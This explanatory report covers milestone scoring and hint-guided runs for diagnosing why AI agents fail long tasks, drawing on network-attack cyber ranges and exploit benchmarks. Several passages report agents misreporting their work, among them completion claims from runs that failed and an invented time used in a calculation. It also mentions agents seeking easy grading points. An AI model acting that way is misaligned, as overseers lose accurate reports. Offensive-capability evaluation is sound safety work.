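# Milestone scoring and hint-guided runs: diagnosing where AI agents fail on long tasks

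## Milestones, hints and the question they are meant to answer

Milestone scoring and guided runs are methods for finding out why an AI agent failed a long task. In milestone scoring, evaluators check which intermediate results the agent reached before it stopped. In a guided run, they repeat the task with help, such as a plan or a series of questions to answer along the way, and see whether the agent gets further. Much of the work on both methods comes from tests of dangerous capabilities, particularly whether an agent can break into a computer network without a person directing it.

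Evaluators need milestones and hints because long tasks are usually scored pass or fail. An agent that goes wrong at the first step scores zero, and so does an agent that completes everything except the last step. An agent also scores zero whether it tried a step but lacked the skill for it, or had the skill but didn't see that the step came next.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, met this problem in April 2026. It ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network focused on operational technology (the computer systems that control industrial equipment). The model did not complete the attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, so its failure is poor evidence of whether it can attack industrial systems. In May,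 AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (version) of the model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must find a generated value, carry out a sequence of other actions and then use the value. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs. It never saw the value in nine of the ten failed runs, and it completed five of the six runs in which it saw the value. Fifteen runs is a small sample, but the failures are plainly weak evidence of poor memory.

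### Planning and execution

An agent is a language model inside software that lets it take actions, see the results and continue over many steps. That software, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits, is the scaffold. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an agent in nearly the same way, as at least one model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. Every test of an agent therefore tests a model and a scaffold together, and a weakness in the result can come from either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, ranks separating the two contributions as the field's most consequential open measurement problem.

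Planning means deciding which subgoals to pursue and in what order, including when to change course. Execution means carrying out a given subgoal correctly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with an agent that books a flight. The agent is planning when it decides to check times, baggage rules and reviews, then apply discounts, then choose. It is executing when it looks up each item and combines it with what it already has. They treat knowledge of how to do each kind of step as a further ingredient. We can say that an agent has a skill when it has that knowledge and can apply it.

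Sinha and colleagues argue that execution failures are easy to mistake for planning failures, because a model can follow a correct plan for many steps and then make a mistake. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error. It then completes a task of t steps with probability p^t. At p = 0.9, this is 59% for five steps and about 3% for 32 steps, so an agent with a sound plan and every skill it needs can still fail a long task almost every time. The formula is only a rough guide, because real agents sometimes correct their errors and their error rate can change as a task goes on.

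An agent may of course have several deficits at once. The binding limit is the deficit whose removal would raise the success rate most.

### A five-step example

An invented task makes the two methods easier to compare. A town library has closed, and its former treasurer wants to know how much it spent on heating in 2009. The annual report for that year is missing. The agent gets the treasurer's question and a folder with several hundred old files and programs. The folder contains everything the agent needs, and each step depends on something found in the previous one.

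| Step | What the agent has to do | Result an evaluator can check | The step as a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the index of old backups and look up the 2009 accounts | The name of the right backup file, "store 14" | Which backup file holds the 2009 accounts? |
| 2 | Repair the library's conversion program, which crashes, and use it to turn the backup into a readable table | A table with 2,316 rows | After you repair the conversion program and run it on the backup, how many rows does the table have? |
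| 3 | Open the code list named at the top of the table and find the account number for heating | Account number 417 | Which account number stands for heating? |
| 4 | Add up the entries under that number | £9,340 | What do the entries under account 417 add up to? |
| 5 | Read the note in the code list about invoices that a clerk entered twice, and subtract the £1,120 of duplicates | £8,220 | How much did the library spend on heating in 2009? |

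The results in the third column are milestones, which are intermediate states or results that an evaluator can check. The questions in the last column turn the steps into subtasks, which are parts of the task that the evaluator asks about separately, each with its own answer. The last question is the treasurer's original one, so an evaluator can compare an agent's answers to it with and without the other four questions.

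In an unguided run, the agent gets the goal and the starting materials but no help. Three such runs might all fail in different ways. In the first, the agent opens files at random until its budget runs out, without finding the index. In the second, it finds the backup but never produces a readable table. In the third, it does everything except read the note about duplicates, and submits £9,340. Pass-or-fail scoring gives all three runs zero. Partial credit gives a partly completed task a score between 0 and 1. If all milestones count equally, the three runs score 0, 0.2 and 0.8.

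The milestone record shows where an agent stopped, but not why. An agent that scores 0.2 may have tried and failed to repair the conversion program, or it may never have noticed the program among the other files. The log of the run may show which happened, but if the agent never attempted the repair, the log cannot show whether it could have succeeded.

A guided run is a run of the same task in which the agent also gets subtasks, hints, a plan or partial solutions. The guidance gap is the difference that this help makes on the same tasks:

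guidance gap = success rate in guided runs − success rate in unguided runs

Suppose that agents A and B each make 20 unguided attempts at the library task and succeed twice. Nearly all of their failed runs stop before the readable table. The evaluator then gives both agents the five questions in order. Agent B now succeeds in 3 of 20 runs, a guidance gap of 5 percentage points, and its logs contain repeated failed repairs, which suggests that it lacks a programming skill. Agent A succeeds in 14 of 20, a gap of 60 points, so it can apparently do the steps when guided. But the second question gave both agents a fact as well as a direction, because it told them that the folder contains a conversion program and that the program is broken. The evaluator cannot tell from the gap alone whether A had been missing the fact or the direction.

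A guidance gap is meaningful only if the guided and unguided success rates allow the same number of attempts. Evaluators often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Agent A succeeds in 10% of single unguided attempts, which gives a pass@12 of 72%. Comparing that figure with its 70% success rate in single guided attempts would hide the gap between 10% and 70%.

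### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

The two main forms of cybersecurity test are capture-the-flag tasks, which an agent solves by recovering a secret string (the flag), and cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where evaluators can test multi-step attacks. As AISI points out, even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test particular skills in isolation, while a real attack on a network requires chaining dozens of steps across many machines. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. AISI's progress charts mark named milestones along the chain.

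Subtracting an agent's score on long scenarios from its score on isolated skills may not show how much it loses to poor planning. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 narrow challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on scenarios that also demand planning, adaptation and recovery from failures. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from planning, because the first counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, the second is an average, and the two sets contain different problems.

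Guided runs avoid part of this difficulty because the task stays the same and only the help changes. The form of help varies widely. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) posed subtask questions one after another, OpenAI (2025) supplied either a rough plan or partial code, and *AgentCyberRange* (2026) used graded levels of hints.

Subtasks have another use besides guidance. The strongest models now solve more than 80% of one set of 33 capture-the-flag challenges when they get three attempts at each, according to *CT0* (2026), a report on a small model specialised in cybersecurity. Whole-task scores no longer separate those models, so *CT0* instead counts correct answers to 171 subtasks, with one attempt at each. This score measures how many subtasks an agent can do, but not how much they help it finish the whole task.

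### Why the difference matters for risk

Someone who just wants a working agent may care why it failed only to know what to fix. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities also ask why because they want to know what a model could do after its release, when people will use it differently than the evaluators did. OpenAI describes its own test results as a lower bound because other prompts, longer runs or another scaffold could bring out more capability.

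If an agent has every skill an attack requires and fails only because it cannot put the steps in order, a person may be able to write the plan, a better scaffold may be able to keep track of it, or a newer model may be able to work it out. The attack then succeeds without the agent learning any new skill. But a plan does not get an agent past a step it cannot carry out, just as the five questions did not get Agent B past the broken conversion program. Two agents that both score zero can therefore be at quite different distances from causing harm.

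Evaluators take all these sources of help seriously. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) compares five ways an adversary could improve an agent under a fixed compute budget. To study help from people, AISI commissioned the trial in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which randomly assigned 157 participants to attempt security challenges with or without AI tools. Such a trial measures what a person and a model achieve together, which unguided runs and written lists of hints cannot measure.

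A newer model can change results abruptly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest range, a well-secured company network with no deliberately planted route to compromise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run. The agents received only the objective (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Guidance therefore could not raise the two newer models' success rate on this range, though it might still make them faster or cheaper. Whether it would help GPT-5.6 Sol succeed remains open. Its successors formed and tested hypotheses and also built their own tools, so they could have improved in planning, in skills or in both.

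The contrast between a missing plan and a missing skill is not absolute. A newer model may supply the missing skill as well, and an expert attacker can do the difficult step by hand. A plan is also not always easy to supply, because the evaluator who writes hints already knows the solution, whereas an attacker on an unfamiliar network does not. A diagnosis can also go out of date. When Shao and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model usually found the value it needed, and most of its failures came later in the task.

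*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes knowing why agents fail as critical for targeted improvement. The same is true of agents that attack networks, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that a better understanding of failures could help someone build a more capable attacker.

To tell planning failures from other failures, an evaluator must be able to interpret the gap between an agent's results with and without guidance. Guidance can supply an order of steps, but it can also supply facts, narrow a search, shorten the task or do some of the work. When an agent succeeds only with guidance, under what conditions does this show that planning was what limited it?

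## Dividing a task into milestones and scoring them

To interpret a gap between guided and unguided runs, evaluators need to know how far each run got. They can measure this with a milestone score, which requires four decisions that can each change which agent looks better: which results count as milestones, how to detect each one, how to order and weight them, and how to combine them into a number.

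### Choosing the milestones

A milestone should be something every successful run has to reach. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark that revises a web agent's goal while the agent is working, formally requires this. Its milestones must follow from the goal the agent already has. They must also describe a stage of the task rather than a particular way of using the website, since successful agents may visit different pages or need different numbers of steps.

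The invented library task breaks this rule. Its fourth milestone is £9,340, the total including the duplicate invoices. A careful agent may read the note about duplicates first, leave those invoices out and reach the correct answer of £8,220 without computing £9,340. With equal weights, its run scores 0.8, the same as a run that misses the note. The evaluator could avoid this by dropping the fourth milestone or accepting either total for it.

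Mistakes like this are hard to spot by reading the task, so the usual remedy is to have other people and agents try it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks with an average of 27.25 checkpoints each. XLANG Lab, which built it, had two people complete every task independently and then ran several leading agents on it. The agents sometimes solved tasks in ways the task's writer had not anticipated. The lab looked for correct solutions that scored too low and for ways to earn credit without doing what the user wanted. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the check covers only the waypoints, a driving route passes.

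The evaluator also has to decide how finely to divide the task. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on reproducing the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The team split each requirement into smaller ones until an expert could check each item in less than 15 minutes, which produced 8,316 gradable items. One of each paper's original authors helped write its list, which took several weeks.

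### Detecting the milestones

There are four main ways to detect a milestone. The table applies each to the second milestone of the library task, a readable table with 2,316 rows.

| Method | How it works in the library task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Set question | The agent has to report the number of rows | The question tells the agent what to do |
| Check of the environment | A program looks for a table with 2,316 rows | Reading and understanding leave no trace in the files |
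| Inspection of the run's record | A program searches the log for a successful conversion | A logged action does not show what the agent learned from it |
| Grading by a person or a model | A grader reads the log and decides whether the agent produced the table | People are slow, and both people and models make mistakes |

Set questions are easy to score because each has one correct answer. But they also guide the agent, so the share it answers correctly doesn't measure how far it would have got without them.

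Checks of the environment do not interfere with the run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses them for 46 long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. When a run ends, a program inspects the files, outputs and test results that the agent left behind. A check at the end misses anything the agent achieved and later destroyed, so the enlarged *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeats the checks every 30 minutes during runs of up to three hours. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games or puzzles, where later actions can damage earlier work.

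An agent's claim that it has finished can't replace a check. In the same experiments, 92% of these claims came from runs that never passed.

The run's record can show things that the final state does not. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) extracts five milestones from 2,500 runs of coding agents, including the first time an agent reads a relevant file, the first time it edits one, and the first time a validation command passes. For each milestone, it records whether and at which step the agent got there, and reports separately the runs that never reached it. This is more informative than a score, but some necessary steps still don't appear in the record. In the library task, the log can show that the agent opened the code list, but the evaluator has to infer from the final answer whether it understood the note about duplicates.

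A person or a model has to grade milestones that no program can check. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade the attempts at one paper, so they built a grader from a language model that cost about $66 per attempt. Their best version reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human labels (F1 accounts for both wrongly awarded and wrongly refused credit, and 1 is perfect). *AgencyBench* (2026) reports closer agreement, with a kappa of 0.93 between model and human scores on 50 tasks, where 0 is chance agreement. In *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 web tasks, three candidate graders agreed with people on about 90% of individual items. At that rate, a run with ten model-graded milestones contains one misjudged milestone on average. This matters little for a mean over hundreds of runs, but it can easily mislead someone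 who wants to know where a particular run went wrong.

Many benchmarks therefore combine methods. Kerboua and colleagues let a program alone grade milestones that have an unambiguous result. For other milestones, a program first checks the website's data or the final answer, then a second program looks for patterns in the agent's actions, and finally a model reads the record. Each grader runs only if the previous one did not find the milestone satisfied. This lets correct but unexpected solutions earn credit, but it also means that a single lenient grader is enough to award it. *OSWorld 2.0* limits the effect of model graders' errors by letting them decide only 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any one task.

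### Order

In a few tasks, the milestones can only occur in one order, but more often only some of them depend on each other. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) represents these dependencies as a graph. In one of its tasks, a user wants to send a text message from a phone whose mobile service is off. The agent has to switch the service on and look up the contact, in either order, before calling the messaging tool. Afterwards, the phone's database has to contain the right message.

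Kerboua and colleagues also use a graph, and if an agent fails a milestone, they count every milestone that depends on it as failed. This prevents an agent from getting credit for a late step that it reached by luck. Suppose an agent in the library task opens files at random, finds the code list and notes account number 417. It has made almost no progress, and under this rule it scores zero. But if the scoring fails to detect an early milestone that the agent did reach, the agent also loses credit for every milestone that depends on it.

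*OSWorld 2.0* compares the final state with all checkpoints in any order, which is fairer to agents that take an unusual route than requiring a set order. The detection method can also make order matter. In *AndroidLens* (2025), a model reads the record of a phone agent in segments, by default ten actions at a time. Once it finds an ordered milestone, it looks for the next one only in later steps, so an agent that reached the two in reverse order would get credit for only one.

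### Formulas

The simplest score is the fraction of subtasks solved:

score = subtasks solved / total subtasks

In *Cybench*, Zhang and colleagues report this fraction for every combination of model and task. It was above zero in 58.8% of combinations, although most attempts at the whole task failed. *CT0* instead pools all 171 subtasks, and its strongest comparison model solved 56.1% of them. Pooling gives a task with ten subtasks five times the weight of a task with two.

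Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, measure progress continuously. For tasks with K subgoals, the progress rate after step t is

r(t) = the maximum, over all steps i up to t, of (1/K) × Σ f(s_i, g_k)

where s_i is the state after step i, g_k is a subgoal, and f is 1 if the state matches the subgoal and 0 if it does not. One of their goals is to put a clean egg in the microwave. The subgoals are to open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave, and opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. Because the formula takes the maximum, an agent that later undoes its work keeps its score. That suits the question of how far an agent can get, whereas a check of the final state suits the question of what it would deliver. To make sure that each goal had only one sequence of subgoals, Ma and colleagues edited about 5% of their problems. This removes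 the difficulty of alternative routes from the test, but an evaluator who studies real networks or offices cannot do the same.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, add a bonus for finishing. Their agents do 175 tasks in a simulated software company, and each checkpoint is worth points according to its importance:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

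Their best agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. The formula implies that it earned about 48% of the points on an average task. The bonus increases the penalty for valid routes that skip a checkpoint. The careful agent that answers £8,220 without computing £9,340 loses a fifth of the points and the whole bonus, so it scores 0.4 even though its answer is correct.

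Starace and colleagues arrange their requirements in a tree. Each item at the bottom scores 0 or 1, and every level above it takes a weighted average:

score of a parent = Σ (weight × score of child) / Σ weights

A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. For example, if two children have weights 3 and 1 and score 1 and 0.5, their parent scores 0.875. This is repeated up the tree, and the score at the top is the final score. The items at the bottom are of three types: whether the code appears correct, whether it ran, and whether it produced the paper's result. An attempt without a script for rerunning the experiments scores zero on the last two types. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* uses the same weighted average on a single level, but allows a subtask to score anything between 0 and 1, for instance when an agent reproduces a measurement only approximately.

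ToolSandbox also penalises events that must not happen, which Lu and colleagues call minefields:

score = best average match with the milestones × (1 if the run matches no minefield, otherwise 0)

A program tries every way of assigning milestones to conversation turns that the graph allows, rates each match between 0 and 1, and keeps the highest average. The second factor reduces the whole score to zero after a forbidden event. In one task, the agent needed the current time but had no way to find it. GPT-4 scored zero because it invented a time and used it in a calculation. The penalty is sensible when the test is whether the agent recognises an impossible task. For diagnosis, though, the evaluator has to keep the separate milestone results, because a zero doesn't show how far the run got.

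### One task, two rankings

With equal weights, a library-task run that submits £9,340 scores 0.8 by the fraction of milestones passed but 0.4 by the rule of Xu and colleagues. The lower score alone would not change a ranking. If every milestone requires the one before it and two agents make one run each, the agent that gets further has passed every milestone the other has, so no set of positive weights can rank it lower.

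Averages over several runs are different. Suppose agent C submits £9,340 in all ten of its runs. Agent D completes the task correctly in five runs, passing all five milestones, and in the other five it finds the backup file but gets no further.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Average fraction of milestones | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average score with the completion bonus | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Success rate | 0% | 50% |

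Agent C leads by the fraction of milestones, and D leads with the bonus. Both rankings are correct, but the first measures how far an agent usually gets and the second how often it finishes. The milestone records are more useful here than either average because they show that C always misses the same note, while D has trouble only with the conversion program, and only sometimes.

Other reporting choices matter as much as the bonus. *AgencyBench* counts a task as passed at 60% of the maximum score. With that threshold and equal weights, C would pass all ten runs even though all its answers are wrong. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) proposes scoring an agent by its best progress over several attempts. Over ten runs, D would score 1 on that measure and C 0.8.

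Such reversals also happen in practice. When *OSWorld 2.0* let agents take several actions at once, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but GPT-5.5 had the higher partial score, 49.5% against 48.9%. The partial scores are nearly equal, so the reversal is less reliable than the finding that a clear gap in completion disappears once partial credit counts. Across the 17 models in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, pass rate and average partial score had a rank correlation of 0.74, so the two measures broadly agree, but not closely enough for one to replace the other.

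### Unequal steps and easy points

Equal weights are simple, but the steps of a task are rarely equally hard. In the library task, repairing the conversion program could take hours and looking up an account number takes a minute, yet each adds 0.2 to the score. If an agent learns to do the repair, its score might jump from 0.2 to 0.8 because the next two steps are easy. This one new skill would look like a broad improvement.

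Weights can correct this only if the evaluator knows what they should represent. Starace and colleagues weight items by importance and explicitly not by difficulty. This makes sense for judging how much of a paper an agent has reproduced, but it is less suitable for judging how close the agent is to success, since an easy but important item may carry more weight than the step that every agent fails. Ma and colleagues used equal weights when they adapted ScienceWorld, an existing science simulation, because its original subgoals were sparse and unevenly weighted and did not reflect what the models had achieved.

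Easy or optional steps cause the opposite problem. Suppose the evaluator adds five milestones to the library task that any agent will reach, such as listing the files in the folder and opening one of them. The three unguided runs described earlier, which scored 0, 0.2 and 0.8, now score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The agent that never found the index appears to have done half the work. Agents that can see the grading may also seek out these easy points, which is one reason Starace and colleagues do not show them the list of requirements.

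*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* limits easy credit by giving a low weight to the checks that agents can see, which cover file formats and a few simple examples. Most of the score comes from harder hidden cases. PaperBench offers some evidence that early credit can mislead. Its cheaper version grades only whether the code appears correct, and for OpenAI's o1 the correlation between scores on the two versions was only 0.48.

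For the same reason, a large difference between pass-or-fail and partial scores is hard to interpret. On 30 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, where agents had to reproduce the behaviour of a hidden program, the average score was 0.221 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.653 with partial credit. Pass-or-fail grading certainly discards some progress, and Li, Li and colleagues conclude that it discards a substantial amount. But the size of the difference depends on how much credit the six stages of their scale give for early work, and 0.653 does not mean that the agents were about two thirds of the way to a solution.

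### Letting a model choose the milestones

Writing milestones by hand is slow, so several groups have tried to automate it. In *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes roughly six plans for a task before the agent starts, using only the task's description, the available tools and information about the starting state. A program discards inconsistent plans and keeps the milestones that appear in more than half of the remaining plans. The resulting graphs contained 82% of the tool operations in ToolSandbox's expert graphs, and 84% of the operations in the automatic graphs also appeared in the expert ones.

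The agreement is good, but a majority vote is a weaker test than requiring every successful run to reach a milestone. With six valid plans, a milestone is kept even if two of the plans omit it. If those two plans would work, the graph penalises agents for taking a legitimate route.

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) chooses milestones after the run instead. One model picks out the steps that seem decisive, and a second compares screenshots from before and after each one to check whether the agent achieved that step's goal. A third looks for missing milestones and weak evidence, because many small successes in a long record can hide the one failure that decides the outcome. It can make the first two redo their work. A final model then decides whether the whole run succeeded. On 1,409 runs with known outcomes, the method was on average 18.8 percentage points more accurate than one existing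 approach and 7.7 points more accurate than another.

*OS-Themis* produces a verdict for training agents, not a partial score. An evaluator could still read its milestones to see where a run failed. But the model chooses new milestones for every run, so the share of milestones passed could not be compared across agents.

Milestones can also be inferred from the states that successful runs have in common. *MileGPO* (2026) does this to train agents on household and shopping tasks, and reports that the resulting credit can be noisy unless milestones are also weighted by reliability. A state may occur in many successful runs without having helped any of them. Human approval doesn't show that a milestone is necessary either. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), experts gave automatically generated milestones an average of 4.42 out of 5 and judged fewer than 5% to be hallucinated.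 They rated whether the described elements existed, the order was workable and the level of detail was appropriate, but not whether an agent could succeed by another route.

*DoVer* (2025), a method for debugging groups of cooperating agents, accounts for other routes to a solution more directly. A model condenses a human solution into at most five milestones that do not mention specific tools. Another model marks each milestone as achieved, partly achieved or missed, and separately assesses any other path the agents explored. The evaluator can then distinguish between a run that left the expected path and one that simply stopped.

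## Finding the step where runs stop

Evaluators repeat a task several times and count how many runs get past each milestone, because a single failed run may be bad luck. If an agent stops at the same milestone in most of its runs, either it can't complete that step or something the step depends on went wrong earlier.

### Stopping profiles

Suppose that an agent has to pass the milestones of a task in a fixed order. For each milestone k, an evaluator can calculate two figures:

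share of runs reaching milestone k = runs that passed k / all runs

conditional pass rate at milestone k = runs that passed k / runs that passed k − 1

At the first milestone, the share of all runs that pass equals the conditional pass rate, because every run starts there. The share can never rise as the task goes on, so a low share at a late milestone may come from runs that stopped much earlier. The conditional pass rate leaves out runs that had already stopped. The two figures for all the milestones make up a stopping profile.

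The table gives the profiles of two invented agents, E and F, that each attempt the library task ten times. The fourth milestone now accepts the heating total with or without the duplicate invoices.

| Milestone | E: runs that passed | E: conditional pass rate | F: runs that passed | F: conditional pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Backup file | 9 | 90% | 6 | 60% |
| 2. Readable table | 3 | 33% | 5 | 83% |
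| 3. Account number | 3 | 100% | 4 | 80% |
| 4. Heating total | 3 | 100% | 3 | 75% |
| 5. Corrected total | 2 | 67% | 2 | 67% |

Agents E and F each finish the task in two of ten runs and pass an average of 2.0 milestones. That average is the sum of the shares of runs that pass each milestone, so it can be the same whether most runs stop at one step or a few stop at each of several steps. Six of E's runs stop at the broken conversion program. A few of F's runs stop at the start, and then one more stops at every step.

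The success rate is the product of the conditional pass rates, so the evaluator can estimate how much each step lowers it. If E always got past the conversion program and its other rates stayed the same, it would succeed in 60% of runs instead of 20%. F would gain most from always passing the first step, but that would raise its success rate only to 33%. These estimates may be too optimistic. The three runs in which E produced the table may have got that far for a reason that also helped later, such as a more thorough look through the folder at the start. Runs that someone helped past the conversion program might not have that advantage.

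Another problem is that few runs reach the late steps. E's 67% at the last milestone is based on three runs, and its exact 95% confidence interval is 9% to 99%. Even the 33% at the conversion program, based on nine runs, has an interval of 7% to 70%. With samples this small, the difference between E's 3 of 9 and F's 5 of 6 could be due to chance.

### A profile with two milestones

Larger samples are easier to get when a task is shorter. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which models try to exploit flaws in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model made 250 attempts. An attempt earns half a point for partial control over the program and a full point for a working exploit.

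| Model | Reached the intermediate stage | Produced a working exploit | Conditional pass rate at the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 reach the intermediate stage almost equally often, so nearly all of the difference between them arises afterwards. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities but much worse at developing exploits. The results support the claim about exploits better than the claim about finding vulnerabilities, because the test supplied crashes that an earlier model had already discovered. To pass the first milestone, a model had to choose a promising crash and build on it, but did not have to find a flaw itself.

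The step where most failed runs stop can also differ between models. Of the 29 attempts that Mythos 5 failed, 25 ended before the intermediate stage and only four at the last stage. Anthropic reports in the Mythos 5.1 system card that this successor produced 245 working exploits, 24 more than Mythos 5. If the two tests were otherwise the same, at least 20 of those additional successes must have come from reaching the intermediate stage more often. For Opus 5, better performance at the last stage would have helped far more.

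Like the invented agent C, a real agent can earn a respectable partial score without passing the last milestone. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which gives credit for milestones towards a working exploit for each of 41 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, but did not reach the final milestone for any flaw. The most capable models reached it for an average of 20 flaws.

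### The Last Ones

AISI's 32-step range The Last Ones is a much longer chain. The attacker starts with access to a company network of four subnets and has to take over all of it. AISI's chart groups the steps under nine labels, which The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes as running from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover. Grouping steps makes a profile easier to read when there are only a few runs, but it can make a group look like an obstacle even when none of its steps is especially hard for the agent. For example, an agent that passes each of three steps 80% of the time gets through all three in only 51% of runs.

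The institute's first published comparison, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, covered seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The averages show clear progress, but not where the runs stopped. An average of 9.8 could come from runs that nearly all ended around step 10, or from a mix of runs that ended almost immediately and runs that reached step 20.

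The best single run in that comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours it then estimated for the whole attack, or 43%. That averages about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the ten remaining ones, so an agent that stops at step 22 has more of the work left than the step count suggests. AISI has since raised its estimate for the full range to 20 hours, so these proportions may have changed.

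In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, as many as the best earlier run had reached. But the three complete runs, at 32 steps each, account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The same calculation is possible for Kimi K3, which completed the range once in ten attempts, according to UK AISI / CAISI.

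| Model | Runs that finished | Mean steps, all runs | Mean steps, unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | about 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | 22 | about 18 |

Kimi K3 has a higher overall average than Opus 4.6 only because of its one complete run. That run matters a great deal for judging risk because it shows that the model can sometimes carry out the entire attack. The unfinished runs are more useful for finding where the model usually stops.

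Completions soon became more common. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. An early checkpoint of Opus 5 then finished 8 of 10, according to AISI findings reproduced in Anthropic's system card. The Last Ones is no longer very useful for finding where a model at that level stops, because only two of the ten attempts failed.

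AISI's newer range, Doing Life, has 23 steps and some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it when AISI tested Opus 5. Opus 5 reached step 22, one step further than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, but it completed fewer steps on average than either and passed the later stages less consistently. The furthest step depends on one exceptional run, and more attempts can raise it but not lower it. It is therefore useful for estimating what a model might manage over repeated attempts, but not for finding the step that usually stops it.

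More runs would make these profiles more reliable. If three in ten runs reach a late step, an evaluator needs about 33 runs to observe ten attempts at it. AISI says a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so 33 runs would cost about $2,800. A government institute can afford that, although the price will differ for other models and doesn't include staff time or the computers that simulate the network.

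### Cooling Tower

Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, has only seven steps, but early models did much worse on it. The most recent models in AISI's first comparison averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three. These scores alone don't show that the models were poor at attacking industrial equipment.

But a run can end before it reaches that equipment, as happened to the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview in the range's IT sections. If no run reaches the control system, the share of runs that pass the steps there is zero, but the conditional pass rate for those steps is unknown because it is zero divided by zero. A table of shares makes the agent look incapable of steps it never got to try.

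The newer checkpoint's three completions show that it can sometimes do every step, but not whether other models can. Opus 5 captured at most three of the range's five flags. It completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, and AISI drew no strong conclusion about its ability to attack industrial systems. The order of the models also differs between the two ranges, since Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in most attempts but never completed Cooling Tower. A general ranking of "multi-step ability" would therefore not show what stops Opus 5 on Cooling Tower.

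### When the budget runs out

A run may also stop at a step because the evaluator ends it. AISI limits the number of tokens in every run, and an agent that reaches the limit fails at whatever step it is working on. The list of completed steps looks the same whether the agent reached the limit or ran out of approaches to try.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. At a limit of 10 million, every model would therefore have a success rate of zero, including those that now finish most of their attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and 16 at 100 million. The lower average shows how far it got before the tokens ran out, so an evaluator would have been wrong to treat step 10 as the limit of its ability.

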